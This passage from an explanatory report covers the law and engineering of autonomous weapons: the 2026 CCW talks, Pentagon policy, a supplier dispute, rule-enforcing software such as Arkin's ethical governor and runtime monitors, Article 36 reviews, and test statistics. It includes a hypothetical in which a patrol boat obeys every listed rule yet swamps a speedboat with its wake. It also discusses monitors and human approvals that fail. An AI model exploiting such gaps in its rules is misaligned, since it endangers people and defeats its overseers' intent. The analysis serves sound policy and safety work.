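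Navies would have more trouble with the second rule. An enemy might attack a destroyer with thirty converted speedboats, which are military objectives because of their use. A crew trying to stop them all at once has an unusually good reason to want autonomous guns. The rule would probably need an exception for attackers already closing in on a crewed ship, and negotiators would have to keep that exception from covering a patrol a hundred miles away.

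Human Rights Watch also wanted to prohibit weapons that target people, but told the experts on 1 September that this could wait for negotiations. Its plan depended on the November conference agreeing to hold them.

### Two more years

The CCW's review conference ran from 16 November 2026 until early morning on 21 November. According to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly urged states to negotiate one within a year, before the weapons became established in military practice.

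Instead, the expert group received a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that participants agreed on "develop" instead.

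The supporters of a treaty wanted more than stricter rules. Austria's delegate had argued in September that without shared law each country would adopt its own interpretation, and that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the questions the experts had left open. Panama's delegate doubted there was much point in repeating ten years of discussion. She suggested that if states gave the group another mandate like the last one, they should limit it to five days of meetings.

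Russia argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages for complying with international humanitarian law, and that each state should decide how to control its own. The United States delegate asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about what states already do. India's delegate warned against stigmatising new technology and said that countries face different security threats.

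Some of this was reasonable. For example, the experts had not agreed on when a state must review a weapon again after changing its software, and a treaty that ignored updates would soon be useless. But a state that never wants a treaty also has a reason to ask for more time. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying the Guardian's reporting, states that Russia dragged out the November talks. It adds that Ukraine, which is fighting a war largely with drones, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

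Supporters of a treaty had a majority, but that was not enough because a single state can block a decision in this forum. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's 128 members as ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution that called for negotiations. More than 95 countries backed a treaty during the conference, according to a count by the campaign that Anews reported.

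People who had wanted more from the conference disagreed about the result. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC thought the conference had missed an opportunity.

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. In den Bosch had warned in March that some countries might try this, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as a venue. South Africa wants a treaty, but its delegate opposed moving the talks because the CCW includes states with very different security interests.

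The landmine ban supports arguments on both sides. More than 160 countries joined it without waiting for the major military powers, and it made landmines disreputable in much of the world. But landmines were cheap and old, and many armies could manage without them, whereas armies are buying autonomous weapons because they expect to need them. Some of the countries most exposed to Russia have just left the landmine treaty for similar reasons.

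### The Pentagon's own policy

Until states agree on limits, those on a particular weapon may come mainly from the government that buys it. The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the directive requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and a legal review.

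The 2023 version also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before forces receive them. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals when there is an urgent military need, and some weapons are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend a crewed ship against missiles.

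The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats defend the omission by arguing that one standard cannot suit every weapon. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input at the time of use than a munition circling over a city. The diplomats also worry that fixed standards would hold back American forces against enemies who ignore those standards. At the March 2026 talks, the United States rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

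Flexibility is sensible for the reason the diplomats give, but it makes a breach of the standard hard to prove. If an officer says that twelve seconds of human attention was appropriate for a particular attack, neither she nor her critics can point to a number that proves whether she is right. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani are sympathetic to the American approach but warn that it could become "more formal than substantive" without better safeguards. They suggest minimum review procedures and stricter control for the riskiest functions.

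The directive is also only a policy. The department can rewrite it without asking Congress, and if an American weapon sinks a fisherman's boat, he cannot sue for a breach of the directive. But it does influence design, because the department may refuse to buy a boat from an engineer who ignored it. Ignoring the Geneva elements carries no such risk for the engineer, or any other.

### What a supplier can refuse

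A company can also set limits by selling its product only for some purposes. Such limits led to a public dispute in early 2026 between the Defense Department and Anthropic, an American company whose AI models the department was using. Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused and insisted that the contract allow "any lawful use".

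Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. After the talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

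If both statements were sincere, the two sides largely agreed about which weapons to build in 2026 but disagreed about who should decide. The department has a good argument that a government answerable to voters should set the rules for its armed forces, and that officers cannot stop mid-operation to interpret a supplier's terms. Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer often knows its product's faults better than the customer does. An engineer who knows that her software mistakes one fishing boat in thirty for an attack craft is right to say so, and her company may reasonably refuse to sell it for identifying attack craft.

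The phrase "any lawful use" also provides less protection than it appears to, because no treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons as a class. The department would have to obey IHL, but it would settle most of the disputed questions about human control through its own policy.

One company's refusal has limited effect when others are willing to sell. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, and according to the Lieber Institute, that agreement referred to existing policy requirements for human control. Such a clause can add a limit beyond the policy itself if it fixes the policy as of the day of signing, but if it refers to whatever policy is in force, the department can loosen the limit by changing the directive.

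Whether a supplier can enforce its terms depends on where the software runs. A company that hosts a model on its own computers may notice a forbidden use and cut off access. If it instead hands over software that runs on a boat without a radio link, it can only trust the navy to follow the terms.

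## How can a legal limit be written into a machine?

A navy that doesn't want to depend on a supplier's contract or an operator's attention can try to build a legal limit into the boat. Engineers have to turn the rule into a test that the software runs on each action before carrying it out. This is fairly easy for a rule about where a boat may fire and much harder for a rule about surrender. A rule that requires the boat to act, rather than forbidding an action, needs a different design.

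### Constraints and penalties

At any moment, an armed boat can take one of several actions, such as waiting, turning, signalling or firing. Let a be one of these actions, and let o be the situation as the boat's sensors report it. Each prohibition is a test of whether a is forbidden in o. For example, "do not fire outside the area" forbids a if a is firing and the position in o lies outside the polygon on the chart.

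With a hard constraint, the software chooses in two steps:

P(o) = the available actions that break no prohibition in situation o

choice = the action in P(o) with the highest value U(o, a)

where U measures how much an action helps the mission. The software discards the forbidden actions before it compares values, so it doesn't matter how valuable they would have been.

With a penalty, the software keeps every action on the list but lowers the score of those that break a rule:

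choice = the available action with the highest U(o, a) − λ × V(o, a)

where V is the number of prohibitions the action breaks and λ is the price of each breach.

Suppose an autonomous patrol boat scores 10 points for following a smuggler's speedboat and 60 for shooting out its engine, but a man is sitting next to the engine and a rule forbids the shot. If the penalty for breaking the rule is 40 points, the shot scores 20 and the patrol boat fires. If the penalty is 100, the shot scores −40 and the patrol boat follows. But if the coastguard has wanted this smuggler for years and stopping him is worth 150, the shot scores 50 and the patrol boat fires again. Under a hard constraint, which excludes the forbidden shot whatever its score, the patrol boat follows in all three cases. Designers could set a very high penalty instead, but to be sure it was high enough, they would have to know the largest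 gain any mission could offer.

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on a simulated robot arm. The arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells, and the middle cell was off limits unless a sign permitted entry. One version discarded any push that it predicted would break the law, another only penalised such pushes, and a third ignored the law. Each did 400 runs. On the rule about the middle cell alone, the constrained version complied in 65.5 per cent of runs, the penalty version in 44.8 per cent and the version that ignored the law in 11.3 per cent. But the constrained version got the cube to its goal in only 66 per cent of runs, against 96 per cent for the penalty version.

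The constrained version still broke the rule in about a third of its runs, although it discarded every push it predicted would be illegal. It relied on camera images and a learned model of how the cube would move, and its predictions were off by nearly a quarter of a cell on average. When given the cube's true position, it complied in 93 per cent of runs. A hard constraint can rule out actions that the software predicts will be illegal, but the software can still break the law if its observations or predictions are wrong.

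The engineers also had to decide what counts as being "in" the cell. The constrained version complied in 94.8 per cent of the same runs if the rule applies to the centre of the cube, and in 65.5 per cent if it applies to any part of the cube. Waldner and colleagues point out that someone drafting the rule would never have seen this choice. They suggest that each rule should come with the measurement its drafters had in mind, which would at least show who made the choice. The same choice arises for a gun that may fire only inside a polygon.

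*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) converts each norm into a degree of compliance rather than a yes or no, which software can use to adjust its behaviour continuously. This suits a rule about keeping well clear of swimmers, since passing at 50 metres is better than passing at 20, but it suits the ban on shooting shipwrecked sailors much less well.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues made the best-known attempt to put the law of war into a weapon's software. They called their program an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast, and published a prototype in 2009. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit them with the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning.

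The governor sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor first turns the sensor readings and map data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is close to a hospital". The target must also be identified with a minimum level of certainty, which people set before the mission.

Next, the governor checks its forbidding constraints. Some encode the law of war and stay the same for every mission, and the design requires permission from two people to change them. Others encode the rules of engagement for one mission. If any forbidding constraint applies, the governor blocks the attack.

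If no prohibition applies, the governor still blocks the attack unless it finds an obligating constraint, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys. Communications of the ACM describes this as checking for a "human-generated obligation".

This default is stricter than the law, which does not require a specific order to attack each kind of lawful target. But the obligating constraint also removes the soldier's choice not to shoot. Once somebody has entered "enemy convoys must be engaged", the robot attacks every convoy that passes the other tests.

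Finally, the governor estimates the civilian harm. It considers each weapon and each position from which the robot could release it, discards any combination that would break a prohibition, and looks for the one that does the least harm. It then checks the expected harm against a table that sets how much is permitted at each of five levels of military necessity, from none at the lowest to a high amount at the highest. If no combination is acceptable, the robot doesn't fire, and the governor reports which constraint stopped it.

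Arkin's team tried this on a simulated drone. In one test the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, a risk the table allowed.

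The taxi example shows how the governor deals with proportionality. The governor uses a table that sets how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. The team made up the entries for the demonstration, but armed forces do use such thresholds. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models choose targets, takes its limits on civilian harm from an American military measure called the non-combatant casualty value.

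*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can make sure that a robot classifies a situation correctly, which it must do before it can apply any coded rule. Arkin's team had acknowledged the problem, calling accurate identification of targets "a major assumption" of their research. In the funeral test, the drone could identify the cemetery from a map, and that was enough to stop the attack. If the mourners had been in a field a mile away, the cemetery rule would not have protected them, and the families among them would have depended on the software to recognise them as civilians.

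### Rules about what happened earlier

Some rules depend on the past. A patrol boat may fire a warning shot only after it has signalled, and no camera picture contains the fact that it signalled two minutes ago. Engineers can express such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. A simple example is:

warning shot now → signal sent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes ago

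The arrow means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true too. A program called a runtime monitor logs events and checks the formula each time the boat is about to act.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built such a monitor for AI agents that help military staff plan medical evacuations and supplies. In their main example, an agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft. It then plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list so that a free-text note mentions ammunition, and orders the aircraft to cross. Each step looks acceptable by itself, but carrying ammunition under a medical marking misuses the emblem. The monitor detects the misuse because it keeps a record of the marking, checks the note and tracks the aircraft's position. It also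 tests each step on a copy of the simulated world before allowing it, so it can block the crossing in advance.

Misusing the emblem can amount to perfidy, a war crime, if someone does it to deceive the enemy. Kekatos and colleagues accept that a monitor cannot establish intent, so theirs blocks the crossing based on observable facts alone. That is enough for prevention, because keeping an aircraft on the ground doesn't require proof of intent.

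The monitor gives one of four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied or presumably violated. It gives a "presumably" verdict when the judgement comes from a fallible component, such as the one that reads the cargo list. Its users decide whether a presumed violation blocks the action or goes to a person. In the tested version, the component that read the cargo list only looked for words on a fixed list, so it would probably have missed the ammunition if the cargo list had described it as "spares".

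Even distance can need a careful definition. In one example, an aircraft must land at least four kilometres from an enemy threat. The monitor rejects a landing zone three kilometres away but accepts one 2.5 kilometres away because hills stand between it and the threat. A check that measured only straight-line distance would have rejected both.

Engineers can also examine the rules before a mission by model checking, in which a program searches a mathematical model of the system for any sequence of events that would break a rule. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes how Ghosh and Smith sorted a drone's actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden and analysed them this way. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) found little direct work of this kind on practical systems. Model checking can find a rule-breaking sequence that nobody thought to test, but only if the model contains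 it. A monitor works during the mission and can stop only what its sensors and log reveal.

### Why a duty to act has no safe default

All of these designs work by refusing actions, which is possible because a harmless alternative is nearly always available. A boat that holds its fire and keeps its distance breaks no rule against shooting, so "wait" stays in P(o) however many prohibitions lawyers add, and the software can fall back on it when in doubt.

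If the boat's system can't determine whether shapes in the water are people, doing nothing is not a cautious fallback, because waiting can breach the duty to rescue.

For a computer, the duty has to say when the boat must act. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention, which requires navies to search for the shipwrecked after a battle, sets no number of minutes, so somebody has to choose one. Written as a timed rule, it might be:

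engagement ends at time t → search begins no later than t + T

Without the deadline T, nobody could show that the boat had broken the rule, because it might still begin the required action later. The rule's form is similar to one in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), where a rule specifies a condition and the obligation that applies when the condition holds.

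A monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce a duty to act. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot express a duty such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility", because all its rules are about the past or the present. They include the requirement to evacuate urgent casualties within an hour as a condition on launch, so an aircraft may take off for an urgent casualty only if the casualty occurred within the last hour. Read literally, this formula, though meant to speed up the rescue, would stop an aircraft from taking off 61 minutes after the casualty occurred, and it would not be violated if the aircraft never took off.

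A better approach is to forbid waiting once it would make the boat miss the deadline. Suppose T is 20 minutes and the boat is five kilometres from the wreck. At 30 knots it needs about five and a half minutes to get there, so for the first fourteen and a half minutes it may do something else. After that, P(o) no longer includes "wait" or any other action that would make the boat late. The duty becomes a prohibition that changes over time, which the software can handle like its other prohibitions.

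The drawback is that P(o) can now be empty. Suppose the wreck is 200 metres inside the edge of the boat's authorised area, and a two-knot current carries the survivors outwards. They cross the line in a little over three minutes, before the boat could arrive even if it left at once. Following them would break the area limit, and stopping at the line would break the duty to search. The formula for a hard constraint then cannot select an action, because none is permitted.

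Engineers could avoid this conflict by writing the area limit more carefully. The limit is meant to restrict where the boat attacks, so the software could let the boat cross the line as long as its gun has no power. That doesn't help if the line marks the edge of another state's waters, because crossing it might itself be unlawful.

A lost radio link creates a similar conflict. A navy might program its boats to return home as a precaution when they lose contact, but a boat that lost contact just after a battle would then turn away from people in the water. Here too the navy could cut the power to the gun and leave the engine running. But if an operator has to approve every search, or if the rescue depends on reporting the survivors' position, the boat can't help until the link returns.

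The machine therefore needs a fallback for when it can't carry out a duty. Waldner and colleagues use a logic designed for this, in which a rule can list several duties, each applying if the one before it has failed. Our boat might have to search, release a liferaft if it can't search, and, if it can do neither, record the position and transmit it as soon as the link returns. In the Waldner experiment, a repair duty required the arm to push the cube out of the forbidden cell if the cube got in. This duty came into force 129 times for the constrained version, and in 68 of those cases the cube had never been in the cell.

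An error rate like that would be intolerable for shooting but might be acceptable for rescue, because checking a floating crate wastes fuel and time, while ignoring a swimmer may kill him. In war, however, an enemy who knew the rule could scatter empty lifejackets to lure boats away.

A governor can be designed to make a robot act as well as to forbid actions. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a later version by Shim and Arkin for robots that assist people with Parkinson's disease and their carers, in which the robot intervenes when a patient's or carer's behaviour breaks a rule. The comparison with systems that use force is limited, because a home robot can apologise for an unnecessary intervention and is unlikely to have orders to go somewhere else.

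If two duties still conflict, someone has to rank them. According to *Formal Raising*, Dennis and colleagues verified that an autonomous agent would choose whichever of its available plans a given policy ranked as most ethical. A proof like this shows that the software follows the ranking, but not that the ranking is right, for example that saving twenty sailors ought to rank above staying out of a neighbour's waters.

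### A patrol boat and a speedboat

Suppose a coastguard orders an uncrewed patrol boat to stop a speedboat in peacetime. Lawyers and engineers translate the legal steps, which begin with a signal and allow force only as a last resort, into ten rules. The numbers in the rules are only examples.

| Rule | What the software has to know | What it does if unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **A sensor, clock or log can check** | | |
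| Fire only inside the authorised area | Where the boat is and where its shots will land | Cuts power to the gun |
| Wait 10 seconds after signalling before any warning shot | When it last signalled | Signals again and restarts the clock |
| Fire at most three warning shots, at least 100 metres ahead of the speedboat | Shots fired, range and direction | Holds fire |
| Fire only if an operator approved this shot in the last 10 seconds | When the approval arrived | Holds fire |
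| **Needs interpretation** | | |
| Use no force against a boat in distress | Whether the crew needs help | Assumes distress and offers help |
| Stop using force if the crew surrenders | What slowing down or raised hands mean | Assumes surrender and keeps its distance |
| Use disabling fire only if necessary | Whether milder means could still work | Keeps following |
| Use no disabling fire that is likely to hurt someone | Who is near the engine or out of sight | Holds fire |
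| Fire at a person only to stop an imminent threat to life | What the person intends and who is in danger | Never decides this itself; asks the operator |
| Help anyone in the water | Whether a shape is a person | Goes to look and reports |

The upper four rules make good hard constraints. Engineers could build the shot counter and the area limit as separate circuits, so that a fault in the main software wouldn't disable them. The rules can still fail if an enemy or a smuggler feeds the boat a false position, but their meaning is hard to dispute.

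Under most of the rules that need interpretation, uncertainty leads to less force. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) uses the same default in one of its ten rules of engagement for AI that guards a military checkpoint: "If intent is ambiguous, default to defensive monitoring." Another rule allows lethal force only when sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. But the software would have to infer intent from cues such as speed and direction, so a driver with failed brakes might meet the test.

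"Unsure" also needs a definition. If the patrol boat treats a vessel as in distress whenever the chance is above 5 per cent, smugglers will soon learn to fake distress by waving a shirt. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the boat will fire warning shots at some people who are waving because they are sinking. The coastguard could choose the lower threshold and accept that some smugglers will escape, which is probably right when they threaten nobody. It could also reduce the number who escape by having the patrol boat move closer and check again after thirty seconds, since a crew in real distress is unlikely to speed away.

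The short time available makes all of this harder. Suppose the speedboat is 500 metres from the edge of the authorised area when the patrol boat notices it. At 40 knots, it covers that distance in about 24 seconds. The software might take three seconds to classify the speedboat and four to signal, and it must then wait ten seconds for a response. In those 17 seconds, the speedboat covers 350 metres.

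That leaves seven seconds for the operator to approve a warning shot. If the video takes a second to reach her and her answer takes a second to return, she has five seconds to look for signs of distress and decide. Even if she approves the shot in time, the speedboat will cross the line before its skipper can react, and there is no time to consider disabling fire.

A more realistic schedule might give her twelve seconds for the warning shot, including the delay on the link, then one second to fire it, ten to see whether the speedboat stops, and twenty to study who is near the engine. The whole sequence would then take a minute, in which the speedboat travels about 1.2 kilometres. Detecting the speedboat earlier, perhaps with an aircraft, is often the best way to give a human more time, because faster software would save only two or three seconds.

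An operator may have to approve a shot before the boat fires, or may only have the chance to veto it. Both arrangements can be called human control, but they have different results when the operator doesn't respond. If she spends her five seconds looking at another screen, the boat holds fire under an approval rule but fires under a veto rule.

The 24-second deadline comes from a line on a chart, and the coastguard can let it pass. Usually nothing terrible follows. The speedboat leaves the area, the patrol boat keeps its gun switched off, and somebody else takes over. A patrol boat with the Corsair's top speed of 35 knots would fall behind the speedboat by about 150 metres a minute anyway.

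But suppose the speedboat is full of explosives and a crowded ferry is where the line was. Holding fire is no longer a safe default, because the state also has a duty to protect the passengers. The coastguard has to decide beforehand whether to let the software fire without approval or to accept that approval may come too late. Letting it fire could save the ferry, but the software would have only a few seconds to tell a bomber from a drunk who steers too close to ferries for fun, and such drunks are much more common than bombers. A crewed guard boat or a floating barrier might be better than either option.

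### Judgement written in advance

If there isn't time for judgement during a mission, people can try to write their judgements down beforehand. The checkpoint rules and the patrol boat's table are simple versions of this. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes files that state what an AI agent may do in a form that software can enforce. Its card for an assistant that helps plan military drone missions forbids the assistant to use force by itself and refers every choice of target to a person. This leaves the hardest judgements to people, which works for a planning tool but not for a boat that has lost its radio link.

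Blycha and colleagues go further and propose making the mission plan itself executable. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and attaches a precise rule to a paragraph. The rule states a condition, what the machine may or may not do when that condition holds, and whom the machine must notify. When an officer approves the plan, the rules take effect in the machine, and the record shows who approved them.

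One example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, where radio contact is poor. A chip inside the drone enforces four rules by blocking any manoeuvre that would break them, with or without radio contact. A computer at base applies two more rules by checking the drone's records when contact returns. An order to stop can't reach the drone while it is out of contact, so its authority to continue expires at limits set beforehand in the plan.

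A time limit is a sensible safeguard for an armed machine, but it could go badly wrong for a rescue drone if it expires just as the drone finds a climber in the snow. The planners would need a rule for that case too, such as letting the drone stay above the climber and transmit until its battery runs low.

Blycha and colleagues compare the officer with an investor who decides in advance at what prices to buy and sell shares. If a computer trades at those prices, the trade is fairly hers. The comparison works for responsibility but understates the difficulty. A computer can read a share price exactly, but it has to guess whether "necessary" or "in distress" applies, so an officer who approves the plan also approves somebody's method of guessing.

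How early the law allows people to make these judgements is also an open question, according to a 2021 SIPRI report by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac.

The plan's omissions are a bigger problem. Blycha and colleagues accept that a rule cannot restrain conduct its drafters forgot to mention. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that when an objective omits something people care about, a machine will often push the omitted thing to an extreme. Suppose the plan limits the patrol boat's position, its speed, its shots and how close it may come to the speedboat. To make the speedboat stop without firing, the patrol boat circles it at the closest distance and highest speed the plan allows. The wake swamps the speedboat, which has nine people aboard. The patrol boat has followed every rule in the plan, because the drafters did not think to limit its wake.

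The coastguard can add a rule about wakes the next day. It could also have included a general standard from the start, such as "do not endanger life", and used a language model to check each proposed action against it. Blycha and colleagues suggest combining precise rules with such a standard, and referring an action to a person if it satisfies the rules but seems to violate the standard. This might well have caught the danger from the wake, if the model could predict the effect of waves and produce an answer in time.

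Asking a person works only if it happens rarely. An operator who gets forty questions an hour will start to press "approve" without reading them. If questions became too frequent, Blycha and colleagues would narrow what the machine may do or require a second person's approval. The software can also ask only when something triggers a question. In the case of the boat with the large wake, nothing did, because all the tests had given clear answers.

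People therefore need a way to overrule the plan, and designers must decide how strictly its hard constraints should bind them. Under one of the checkpoint rules, an operator's instructions cannot override the safety limits. That is wise if the operator wants to fire outside the area, but it could be fatal if she wants to send the boat outside it to pick somebody up. Arkin's design included a "negative override", which lets a person stop the robot. For a boat with a duty to rescue, it would make sense to let one person stop the gun at any moment but require two people to loosen a limit on firing. It would also make sense to let a single operator send the unarmed boat across any line on the chart to reach people in the water, unless crossing it would be unlawful.

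## How could anyone show that the limits hold?

An operator who sends a boat across a line with its gun switched off needs to know that the gun really is off. A navy can design every limit well and still not know whether the limits work on the boats it receives. The law requires most states to examine whether they do before using a new weapon.

### What a legal review examines

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (reprinted in the ICRC's online casebook) requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international law that binds the state. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. So lawyers should be involved while engineers can still change the design, and a navy that buys a boat abroad has to review it even if the seller's government already has. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial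 Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that this is one of the few rules of IHL that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. If the weapon passes both tests, she still has to consider whether commanders could use it in line with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The ICRC says she must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use, so she has to understand it well enough to predict what it will do. An armed boat might pass review for use in the open ocean but fail for use in a fishing ground, in which case she should approve it only with conditions.

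Article 36 doesn't specify how to carry out the review. The ICRC's guide for reviewers quotes a commentary saying that the article implies a duty to set up an internal procedure, but the state still judges its own weapon. States also disagree about what IHL requires of autonomous weapons, so two honest reviewers in different countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same boat.

Reviewers may also have little time. In a September 2026 memo, the US defence secretary told his department to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the required information (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). A corrected version, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone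 guidance*).

Ten days may be enough for a lawyer if the engineers have already finished their tests. Counter-drone weapons are also an easier case than armed boats, because most of their targets have nobody on board. But recording every delay as a risk gives officials a reason not to ask for another month of tests, so it would be a bad model for weapons that fire at crewed vessels.

### Changes after approval

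The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if a change alters how it works or what effects it has. This includes changes from machine learning that affect how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

A weapon that keeps learning during a mission might need a new review every few minutes. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think such systems almost certainly cannot go through the testing required before armed forces may use a weapon. The obvious solution is to let the software learn only ashore and freeze it before each mission, so that the reviewer knows what she approved. But frozen software can't adapt when the enemy repaints its boats, so the navy will want updates, perhaps every week in wartime.

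Suppose an update cuts the overall rate at which the software mistakes civilian vessels for attack craft from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. If a tenth of the civilian traffic is fishing boats, and the rate for them has risen from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, the update has tripled the danger to fishermen while making other civilian vessels safer. Neither the overall rate nor a list of the changed lines of code would show this.

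The September memo bars the US military services from repeating a safety review of a counter-drone weapon for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, ExecutiveGov reports. This avoids needless reviews after cosmetic changes, such as new paint. But when the software changes, finding out whether the change is material may take most of the tests the rule was meant to avoid.

### What engineers can prove

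Suppose the rule is that the gun has power only inside the authorised area. For the rule to hold at sea, the software must cut the power whenever the boat's reported position is outside the area, and the reported position must be accurate. Engineers can sometimes prove that the software meets the first condition, but they can only test whether the reported position is accurate.

A proof is possible when the software is simple enough to examine completely. Imagine a small circuit that controls power to the gun. It keeps track of four things:

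- whether the reported position is inside the area (2 possibilities)
- how many seconds ago an operator approved the shot, from 0 to 10, or that there is no valid approval (12)
- how many warning shots the boat has fired, from 0 to 3 (4)
- whether the radio link is working (2)

That makes 2 × 12 × 4 × 2 = 192 possible states. A model checker can follow every step the circuit could take from each state. It will either find a sequence of steps that powers the gun when it shouldn't, or prove that there isn't one.

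The proof still assumes that the chip behaves like the engineers' model of it and that somebody has loaded the right chart. Engineers can allow for ordinary errors in the satellite position. If the reported position is almost always right to within 20 metres, they can draw the boundary 20 metres further in. But no sensible margin would protect against spoofing.

It is much harder to prove anything about software that recognises boats in pictures. There are 256^1,000,000 possible black-and-white pictures with a million pixels and 256 shades, so no computer can check them all. A faster computer wouldn't help, because nobody has a formula for "fishing boat" to check the answers against. Researchers can prove narrower claims, such as that slightly brightening or darkening the pixels of one photograph will not change the software's answer, but such a proof doesn't cover a photograph of a different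 boat.

Similarly, a proof could show that Arkin's ethical governor never approves an attack on anything labelled a hospital, but not that every hospital has the label.

A proof about the gun circuit is still useful because, after a wrongful strike, investigators could concentrate on the sensors, the chart and the people. But most of the mistakes described so far, such as taking a fishing boat for an attack craft, come from false inputs, and the navy has to rely on tests for those.

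### Ten hostile boats among 2,000

Test results are easy to misread when the target is rare. Suppose 2,000 boats pass through a strait in a day, and 10 of them are hostile. The software flags 95 per cent of the hostile boats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

correct alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.01 × 1,990 ≈ 20

innocent share of flagged boats = 20 ÷ (20 + 9.5) ≈ 68 per cent

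So about two in three flagged boats are innocent. An autonomous boat that fired at every alarm would attack about 20 innocent vessels a day. The supplier could still honestly call the software 99 per cent accurate, since it classifies about 1,980 of the 2,000 boats correctly. Software that never flagged anything would be 99.5 per cent accurate.

The innocent share is so large because nearly all the boats are innocent. Outside an enemy naval base, with 10 hostile boats and only 10 others, the same software would give 9.5 correct alarms and 0.1 false ones. To judge the software, a reviewer therefore needs to know both its error rates and where the navy will use it.

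To keep innocent boats to one in a hundred of those flagged in the strait, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one in every 21,000 innocent boats. Adding a second sensor might be cheaper than making the software that accurate. If it had the same error rates as the first and the two made mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would leave about 9 correct alarms and 0.2 false ones.

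But different sensors often make the same mistakes. A fishing boat with an unusually powerful engine might fool both a microphone and a heat camera. A human operator is not fully independent either, because she has usually seen the software's label before she looks at the picture.

### Three thousand clean trials

How many tests would it take to show that failures are rare? Suppose testers run n independent trials and the software never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The testers can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5 per cent:

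(1 − p)^n < 0.05, which is true when p is greater than about 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

If each trial takes an hour at sea, that is 125 days of testing with one boat running day and night. If the software fails once, the testers need about 4,750 trials in total to support the same claim. If engineers then correct the fault, the earlier trials tested different software, so strictly the testers have to start again.

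Even 3,000 trials without a failure would be weak support for using the system on the thirty-day patrol described earlier, in which about 1,440 vessels enter the area. Those trials would only just rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, and at that rate the chance of at least one mistaken strike during the patrol would be about 76 per cent. The patrol example assumed a rate of one in 10,000, which would take 30,000 trials without a failure to support. The rate of one in 21,000 in the strait would take more than 60,000.

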